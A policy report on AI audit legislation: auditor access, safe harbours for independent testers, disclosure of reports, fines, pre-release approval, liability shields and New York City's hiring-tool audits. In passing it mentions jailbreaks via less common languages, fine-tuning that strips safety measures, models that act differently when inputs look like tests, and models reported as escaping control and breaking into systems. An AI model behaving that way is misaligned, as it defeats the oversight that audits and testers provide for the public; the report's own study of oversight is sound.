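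An auditor can usually manage without a privileged memo, because privilege protects communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts. She can still read the original logs and interview the engineers. If a law does require developers to hand over privileged documents, it should say that giving them to an auditor does not waive the privilege. Congress has done this for banks that give documents to their regulators. A state could pass a similar rule for AI auditors, though federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims. Illinois's access clause does not mention privilege, so a cautious developer may withhold anything its lawyers have written.

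### How three texts define access

New York legislators dropped outside audits from the RAISE Act in 2025, but a later bill, New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would require annual outside verification. It was still in committee in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets rules for evaluations of general-purpose models by the Commission or experts it appoints. The table compares the bill and the regulation with the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly.

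| | Illinois Act | New York bill | EU regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets access | An auditor the developer hires | A verifier the developer hires, with state accreditation from 2029 | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| What they can see | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | Much the same, plus everything the developer has submitted to the regulator under the law | Whatever suits the evaluation, potentially including source code, weights and everything employees can access |
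| Who decides how much is enough | The Act names nobody | The regulator, in rules due by July 1, 2028 | The Commission, in each decision |
| Who sets security rules | The developer | The regulator | The Commission, which checks the experts' security before appointing them |

The Illinois Act is weakest at resolving disagreements. If Alder and its auditor disagree about whether the raw test logs are "reasonably necessary", the Act provides no quick way to settle the dispute. The auditor can describe in her report what she reviewed, and the Attorney General might eventually sue. But a developer that can replace its auditor the next year will often get its way before any lawsuit. New York's bill would let a regulator set general rules on such questions in advance and require it to review them every year.

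The EU regulation addresses several ways a developer could obstruct a test without openly refusing it. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed for the developer's systems. Speed matters because, at one run a second, 3 million runs would take almost 35 days. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the evaluators' activity where the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality requires it. Otherwise, the developer might read the evaluators' prompts and block those prompts before the evaluation ended. But logs help to detect theft, so it would be safer to have an independent custodian keep them until the evaluation was over.

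These strong powers apply only to the Commission's own evaluations. For outside evaluators whom developers engage, the EU's code of practice still requires only "appropriate" access. An American drafter could apply the EU's list of possible types of access to hired auditors, give a regulator a week or two to settle disputes, and require the audit report to list every request the developer refused.

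### How companies deter uninvited testers

Many people test AI systems without any contractual relationship with the developer. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "third-party audit" for work by such people, who include researchers, journalists and affected communities.

Uninvited testers have found important flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists outside studies of models already in use. These studies showed that attackers could get around safeguards by writing in less common languages, and that customers could remove safety measures through a company's own fine-tuning service. An artist who tested the image generator Midjourney found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem".

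Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Companies' terms of service typically forbid attempts to get around safeguards or produce harmful content, and a researcher can hardly test a safeguard without trying to get around it. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. A researcher who loses an account may also lose hundreds of dollars and the means to continue unrelated work. Some companies also block the person's credit card and email address, which makes it difficult to open a new account.

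Researchers also fear lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets American companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI, responding to the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

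According to Longpre and colleagues, this uncertainty leads some researchers to study milder problems, delay publication or share findings only with close contacts. Researchers with good connections at a company also seemed more likely to get into its access programme. They based these observations on informal discussions among colleagues, and acknowledge that the sample left out people whom the rules had deterred completely. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The evidence shows that some researchers have good reason to worry, but nobody knows how much research the rules have prevented.

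### What a research safe harbour would grant

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, with a reasoned appeal and reinstatement for anyone suspended by mistake. Both would cover testing for any model behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including biased and abusive content as well as security flaws.

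Suppose a biologist discovers that Alder's filter fails when she writes in Portuguese. To qualify for protection, she would have to:

- report the flaw promptly;
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users;
- stop testing and report to Alder if she came across other people's data, and delete any copies.

Alder could not sue her for breaking its terms, and would restore her account if an automated system had closed it. She could still be prosecuted, because a company cannot waive criminal law. This matters most for researchers who study illegal images, since producing one even for a test can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection.

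Companies can fairly object that they cannot tell a researcher from a criminal during testing. This matters less for lawsuits, because a court can judge the person's conduct afterwards, but much more for deciding when to close an account. Suppose each attempt to defeat Alder's filter has a 1 per cent chance of success. If Alder closes an account after ten attempts, a criminal has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding with that account. If it allows 1,000 attempts, he is almost certain to succeed.

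Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, public bodies or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. The approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse. A company unwilling to share the decision about who gets access could instead run a transparent appeals process. Advance approval makes sense for testing whether a model will help with weapons, where one success could be disastrous. For research on bias or copyright, it would exclude too many independent researchers, and appeals should be enough. Under either arrangement, Longpre and colleagues insist that the company should not alone decide what counts as good faith.

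In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group proposed standard reports for the flaws that researchers find, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to every company that a flaw might affect. Carlini had described the need for such a system at the 2024 workshop, explaining that when he finds a flaw in a model that many companies have built into their products, it is unclear which of them he should tell.

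Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but want them to be conditional on following established best practices and to leave no "liability gap". A careless tester who damaged a hospital's system, for example, should still have to compensate the hospital.

### What companies and governments have done since

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024 and found that their safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had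 acted in good faith. OpenAI had extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the safe harbour proposal, which suggests some companies were open to persuasion.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard promise that other companies can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an adopting company promises not to sue or report good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from conflicting terms of service, and to confirm their good faith on request if someone else sues them. It covers "unintended outcomes" as well as flaws, which makes it much broader than a typical security policy. But it protects only research that the tester reports to the company, and it does not promise to restore a closed account or name an independent judge of good faith.

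The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, comes close to offering a safe harbour. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. However, evaluators apply to the developer for access, so the promise does not protect someone who tests a model without asking.

American law protects security researchers somewhat better than people who test for bias or other harms. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but researchers cannot enforce that policy in court, and companies can still sue. In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to exempt research into AI bias and similar problems from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's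 *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the decision as partly favorable because it suggested that several common testing techniques may not violate Section 1201.

None of the ten state frontier-AI measures examined in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review from August 2026, contained a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. The measures came from seven states and included the laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Several used the phrase "good faith", but only for developers' statements or employees who report wrongdoing. According to the review, the laws could also make research harder indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to block requests that look like hacking, even when the user has permission to test the system. The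 review presents this as an inference, since no statute requires such blocking.

Blocking was already a problem without these laws. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, and its staff had to use an open model on their own computers. The review proposes a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is allowed to test. This would help people who use AI to examine other systems, but researchers testing the AI model itself would still need the protections that Longpre and colleagues described.

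### Why appointed auditors are not enough

Researchers and campaign groups argue that appointed auditors investigate narrower questions than uninvited testers do. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a conformity assessment checks for compliance, while researchers and civil-society groups look for harm, whether or not a rule forbids it. An auditor applying Alder's framework would have no reason to test the pathogen filter in Portuguese unless the framework mentioned languages, but the biologist might try it because she speaks Portuguese.

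The number and variety of testers also matter. A team of 15 auditors cannot know how a model treats every language, disability or profession, and it has limited time to examine the model. Canetti and colleagues argue that checking works best when several independent parties, including ordinary users, do it publicly and continue after release. Uninvited testers also don't risk losing a fee, although an academic may still hope for a grant or a job from a developer.

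Developers do not generally deny that outsiders find useful things. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that the company needed outside red-teaming, specialist assessments and independent research, but that there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust on which subjects. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality and that few organisations can do rigorous, secure work. These are good reasons not to give every volunteer a model's weights, but much weaker reasons to ban a researcher who uses the same service as millions of customers.

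Uninvited testers usually have only black-box access. They cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, or learn from their prompts that a model escaped in March. They may also have no way to test systems that make decisions about people, because a rejected job applicant, for example, never gets an account on the hiring tool. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for giving researchers and civil-society groups no right to data or models. The EU's law on large online platforms gives vetted researchers some access to data, and Hartmann and colleagues want similar access at least for high-risk AI systems.

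A legislature could connect auditing with outside research by requiring the auditor to check how the developer treated outside researchers. The auditor would compare the flaw reports the developer received with the fixes it made, and examine a sample of the accounts it had suspended for suspicious testing. If Alder had closed the biologist's account and left the Portuguese flaw unfixed, the auditor would have to report both.

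## Deciding who sees the report and what follows from it

Suppose Alder's auditor finds that the company ran only 18 of the 20 safety tests its framework required before a release. Her finding could go to a regulator, the newspapers or only Alder's managers. Alder might have to explain itself, pay a fine or lose the right to sell the model. A drafter should decide together who sees a report and what follows from it, because a company will argue harder over an auditor's wording when more people will read it and the consequences are more serious.

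### Full report, redacted copy, summary or nothing

| What leaves the company | What the public learns about Alder | Main weakness | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full report, to a regulator only | Nothing, unless officials act | The public has to trust the officials | Great American AI Act draft, with industry-wide summaries for the public |
| A redacted report, to everyone | Roughly which tests it skipped, and why | Alder may black out too much | Illinois |
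| A public summary | Perhaps "18 of 20 tests", perhaps "largely complied" | The writer chooses what to stress | California's AB 1018 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Only managers can act on it | An audit that a company commissions for itself |

Illinois combines these options by requiring both a summary and a redacted copy, but its officials may learn no more than the public does. Under two California bills on companion chatbots, by contrast, the Attorney General could pass specified information from an audit report to other agencies and prosecutors, according to a July 2026 description by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

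The rules on redaction can matter as much as the choice of document. If the auditor writes that Alder skipped two tests of whether its model would help with a particular pathogen, blacking out the pathogen's name protects the public and leaves the breach visible, but blacking out the number of tests would hide it. Anthropic's framework would let the evaluator comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate. It would be simpler to send a regulator the redacted and unredacted versions and let it order the developer to restore text.

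### Whether publicity makes companies less candid

An engineer who expects her answers to be published will word them carefully. She may tell the auditor that her employer, Alder, "deferred" two tests, when she would have told a colleague that her manager cancelled them to meet a launch date. Alder may also send a lawyer to sit in on the interview.

Some American safety systems rely on this reasoning. Banks generally may not reveal the ratings that government examiners give them. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people say more when it is safe to do so. But while NASA protects the identities of those who report hazards, it still publishes warnings about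 the hazards.

Supporters of publication reply that a secret report cannot give the public any reason to trust a company. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, and its depositors knew nothing about them. In 2009, the Federal Reserve published stress-test results for 19 large banks, which showed that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. Many economists think that publication helped restore confidence, although the government had also promised to supply capital if investors would not.

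Campaign groups already have little trust in AI companies. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about models escaping control, and asked for compulsory, independent and transparent audits (ARI, 2026).

Secrecy also fails when managers already know about a problem and approve of it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an audit of American Airlines' booking program, which other airlines also used in the 1980s. The audit found that the program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. A confidential report to the airline's president would have changed nothing, because he defended this to Congress as the whole point of building the system, and regulations followed only after that.

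A law can protect staff who speak candidly to the auditor and still make the result public. The auditor would publish her conclusions and the supporting facts but keep interview notes and the names of junior staff confidential. She could also withhold details of a flaw in a safeguard for a fixed period, say 90 days, so that Alder could fix it before criminals learned of it.

### From a duty to explain to a ban on release

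The mildest consequence would be requiring Alder to explain publicly why it skipped the tests. That may be enough if the reason is good, for example that a better test had replaced them. A stricter consequence would be a deadline for repairs. Alder would have to run the two tests within 30 days, and the auditor would check that it had. Illinois requires neither from the developer.

A regulator could instead restrict the model, perhaps by limiting it to approved customers until Alder finished testing. The most severe options would be to stop the release or order the model's withdrawal. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a July 2026 bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

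Fines fall between these extremes. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty in the Great American AI Act draft as $1 million per violation, including for failing to report a hazard that an auditor had found. Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small compared with a large developer's revenue.

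| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million, the Illinois threshold | 0.2% | 18 hours | 2.2 days |
| $4 billion, as at Alder | 0.025% | 2.2 hours | 6.6 hours |
| $40 billion | 0.0025% | 13 minutes | 39 minutes |

Alder pays its auditor $1 million a year. If it refused to hire one, the maximum fine for a first violation would equal the fee it saved. Levi and colleagues note that the same limits on fines apply to a developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, and that such an incident could embarrass the developer far more than the fine.

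A fine deters a violation only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance of having to pay it and *G* is what the company gains from the violation. Suppose the two skipped tests would have taken four weeks, and each week of earlier sales was worth $5 million to Alder. It gained $20 million. Even if a court counted each test as a separate violation and Alder was certain to be caught, the maximum fine would be $4 million. With a 30 per cent chance of having to pay, the fine would need to exceed $67 million, or about 1.7 per cent of Alder's revenue.

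The EU's AI Act allows fines in that range. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alder's maximum would be $120 million. The fixed amount sets the maximum for a small company like the imaginary Birch, because 3 per cent of its $60 million in revenue is only $1.8 million.

The Illinois clause can still be useful despite its small fines, because a published report can cost a company much more in lost business than the state can fine it. If three banks each cancelled a $10 million contract after reading that Alder had skipped tests, Alder would lose more than it had gained. The redaction rules are therefore especially important in Illinois, since customers who cannot tell what the auditor found will not cancel over it.

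### Approval before release

Most audit laws let a developer release a model first and hold the developer accountable afterward. An approval regime requires the developer to get permission before release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes the best-known case for letting an agency like the FAA block or reverse a release in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. Either the agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. He explains that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and rules written then could easily have missed them.

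The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before passengers can fly in it, and it can ground the aircraft afterwards, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019. The case for checking in advance is in one respect even stronger for AI, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Withdrawing a model is much easier if customers can reach it only through Alder's servers.

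The analogy is weaker on standards. For large passenger aircraft, the FAA expects a failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure with decades of data on metal fatigue and engine faults, but nobody can support such a figure for a model that might behave differently when its inputs look like a test. An AI agency approving models would therefore have to rely on judgement much more than the FAA does.

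American legislators have several times proposed requiring approval, or something close to it, before developers release AI models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made the most powerful developers submit models to an Energy Department testing programme before selling them. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a news release on Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026) had argued that September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

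The federal government had already moved towards approving model releases without a statute. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that President Trump's order of June 2 only encouraged companies to share models with government auditors a month before release. By August, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators were asking who would decide on releases and foreign access, and under what legal authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and said that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Even a company that dislikes licensing might prefer a statute, because it would give the company written criteria and a court to appeal to.

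The most obvious objection is delay. Officials have a reason to be slow, because the public will be angry if they approve a harmful model, but few people will notice the benefits they lose when a good one is held back. Amodei himself warns about delay in medicine, where he says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A frontier model could be obsolete in months. In 1992, Congress dealt with slow drug reviews by charging manufacturers fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for decisions. An AI law could do the same, but it would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if silence counts as approval, and block safe ones if it counts as refusal. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the agency one short extension if it publishes its reasons.

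Approval could also protect large companies from small ones. Suppose that testing a model for four kinds of risk takes 40 specialists a month and costs $1 million. Alder would pay less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue to test seven models a year. Birch would pay 1.7 per cent to test its only model, and a four-week wait could cost it about 8 per cent of a year's sales. Anthropic supports approval and has an interest in it, because it would gain from weaker competition. Exempting Birch would solve the competition problem, but its model could be as dangerous as Alder's, so public funding for the tests would be better. Neither remedy would stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights abroad.

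Critics also doubt that officials would know enough to decide well. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. Amodei would therefore limit the agency's powers, but a list of grounds for blocking a model can also become a list of excuses for releasing one. According to Hashim, Anthropic's leaked draft bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

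These objections are strongest against a rule that covers every model. A legislature could require approval only for models that reach a stated level of danger in testing, or whose weights the developer plans to publish, and let developers release other models after notifying the agency.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

A law can also give companies that do well in an audit a liability shield, which makes them harder to sue. California's SB 813 originally proposed one of the most generous shields, but almost all of that protection was later removed.

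The March 2025 version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a defendant who proved it would have won unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" from damages for injury and property damage.

A hypothetical case illustrates how the bill changed. Alder's engineers carelessly ignore a warning about a fault in a certified model, and the fault later causes a delivery robot running the model to hit a pedestrian.

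| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit | The pedestrian's lawsuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | She loses against both Alder and the robot's operator |
| Amendment of spring 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care until it finds evidence to the contrary | The ignored warning can defeat the presumption, which does not protect the operator |
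| June 2026 | None in the text | Ordinary negligence law applies |
| July 2026 amendment and enacted law | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | Alder can show the jury its audit, and she can still win |

The first change was the largest. A person suing for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of care that contrary evidence can overcome adds little. The wording enacted in SB 813 is close to the usual American rule that following a safety regulation is evidence of care but does not settle the case. It may still help companies slightly by making judges less likely to exclude an audit from evidence.

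Companies want liability shields because a jury judges their precautions after an accident, when the danger looks obvious. A developer may also worry about harm from products that its customers built without its knowledge. A shield would make the cost of liability easier to predict and insure against. In SB 813, certification was voluntary, and the shield was the main inducement to seek it. That reason for a shield is much weaker when the law requires audits.

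Three trade associations, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, opposed the 2025 version despite the shield. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifying body itself, sponsored the bill.

Trial lawyers objected that the shield would help companies precisely when a certifier had done its job badly. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already tell a court it had followed a good standard. If the standard was poor, they saw no reason why an injured person should lose her claim. These lawyers earn fees from such lawsuits, but consumer and children's groups with no such interest agreed with them. In those groups' example, the developer of a certified armed drone would owe nothing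 if the drone accidentally brought down a passenger aircraft.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee also worried that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and that a company using its product might avoid investigating a fault in case the investigation made later harm look intentional. Another concern was that certifiers competing for clients could lower their standards. A shield would make this problem worse than it is with ordinary audits. If a certificate saved Alder $50 million in expected damages, Alder would have a far stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier than it now has to look for a lenient auditor.

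In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the most thorough form of federal approval protects medical device makers from most state-law safety claims. A year later it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a claim that the label's warning was inadequate. The device rule depends on a public agency examining a product in detail before sale. An annual check of whether Alder followed its own framework is far too weak a basis for similar protection.

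### A shield without an auditor: Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, is separate from the Measures Act that Governor Pritzker signed. As introduced, SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or a model's autonomous criminal conduct.

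To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a transparency report. It could redact "proprietary information" from both documents. The protocol had to describe "whether and how" the developer would use third parties, but the developer did not have to use any. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

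Alder could have qualified for the shield with its useless pathogen quiz. If its model then helped someone kill 150 people, and a court found Alder careless but not reckless, the families could recover nothing from Alder. The shield would not apply if the same carelessness led to five deaths, because the harm would be too small, so Alder would be better protected against the larger disaster.

A defender of SB 3444 could reply that a single catastrophe might bankrupt any developer and that no insurer would cover it. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957. It limited plant operators' liability but also arranged compensation for victims. Operators now have to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion. SB 3444 limited developers' liability but did not arrange compensation for victims.

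### When the report becomes evidence against the company

Companies also fear that an honest audit will help people sue them. Cooley warns that an auditor's findings may become evidence in lawsuits. The danger is greatest for harm that occurs after the report. Before the audit, Alder might claim that its managers did not know about the two skipped tests. If the managers learn about them from the audit and do nothing, a jury may treat later harm as conscious disregard for safety, which can lead to punitive damages.

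That is partly how an audit is meant to work, because it gives managers a strong reason to fix what the auditor found. But it also gives them a reason to choose an auditor who writes vaguely, or to ask for criticism by telephone rather than in writing. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one, which is sensible, though a company could also use the trial to learn which records to keep from the real auditor.

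American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, so Alder need not fear that running the two tests late will be treated as an admission of negligence. But the rule usually does not cover the report that recommended the repair.

Audit reports could be protected without hiding the facts, as accident reports are. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about aircraft crashes, but federal law bars the use of the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual findings. Under a similar rule, the pedestrian could show a jury that Alder ran 18 of 20 tests, but not the auditor's opinion that Alder's safety culture was poor. She would have to hire her own expert to argue that, which might cost more than an injured person can afford.

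Lowering fines for companies that correct their mistakes would not affect victims' rights. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The company may still have to give up any money it made from the violation. A state could offer developers similar terms for problems they reported before the auditor found them. Alder would then have a reason to disclose the skipped tests early, but it could still lose the $20 million it gained by skipping them.

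## How compulsory audits have worked in New York City and under EU platform law

Two audit requirements have been in force long enough to show how companies respond to them. New York City has enforced yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023 and requires them to have an independent audit every year. Few New York employers have published an audit, and nobody can tell how many of the others were required to. The European platforms publish their audits, but they choose and pay the auditors themselves.

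### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must test a tool for disparate impact, or worse outcomes for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended them. An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

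These duties fall on the employer that uses the hypothetical hiring tool, not on the software firm that sells it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. The software firm may arrange an audit of the tool, but the employer must still make sure one exists.

The main statistic in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.28, and the impact ratio for women is

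0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

American regulators have long used 0.8 as a warning level under the four-fifths rule, which is only a rule of thumb. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time with 100 applicants of each sex, but almost never with 1,000 of each.

Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which can reveal bias that the separate figures hide. Suppose 50 white men, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 50 Black women apply, and the tool selects 25 of the white men, 25 of the Black women, 15 of the Black men and 15 of the white women. Men and women are selected at the same rate overall, and so are white and Black applicants, but the ratio for Black men is 0.60.

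Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose half of the 100 men and half of the 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the published audit would still report a ratio of 1.

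An employer whose tool has a low ratio, such as 0.70, must publish the figure but can keep using the tool. The law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. But federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit.

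### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view in October and November 2023. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to investigate 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit report and a notice to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to point out anything the search had missed.

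They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

These figures probably understate compliance somewhat. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and employers that hire warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently. But an audit that a trained student cannot find in half an hour is of little use to an ordinary applicant, and the students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages.

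### Why an employer's silence proves nothing

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, so the study does not show that about 95 per cent of the employers broke it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

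Suppose one employer gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35 per cent and the CV 25 per cent. That employer needs an audit, but a second employer that uses the same tool and swaps the weights of the score and the interview does not. Applicants cannot see the weights. Each employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that judgement.

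Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has complied. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, with different legal consequences.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
| --- | --- |
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but has never heard of the law | Yes |
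| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since it must post the audit summary clearly and conspicuously |

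Any compliance rate is meaningless without knowing how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. The 18 published audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 employers used them, but only 6 per cent if 300 did. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This may be an effect of the law, but nobody knows whether the human decisions that replaced the tools are fairer.

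An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason not to publish it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 could help rejected applicants win a larger sum. The risk of federal enforcement has fallen since the study, because President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits are still possible, so a lawyer might advise a client to decide that its tool is not covered by the law.

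The published results are consistent with employers hiding bad audits. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors told the same research group that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the study began. This is a good reason not to treat the published ratios as typical, though it doesn't prove that employers systematically hide bad audits.

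### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aim of New York City's law but thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out poorly but makes the later ones possible. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted its rules blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers for the narrow definition of which tools the law covers.

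Getting data was one of the auditors' biggest practical problems. The employer had the legal duty, but the vendor often held the data and had no obligation to share it. Auditors said some vendors worried about trade secrets and some contracts barred disclosure. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process and said his side had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed.

Some employers had no usable data either. The city forbids auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees reported that people still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because that is roughly the split in the national population. Another auditor pointed out that a dishonest auditor could easily select records that made a tool look good, since the city gave almost no guidance on sampling.

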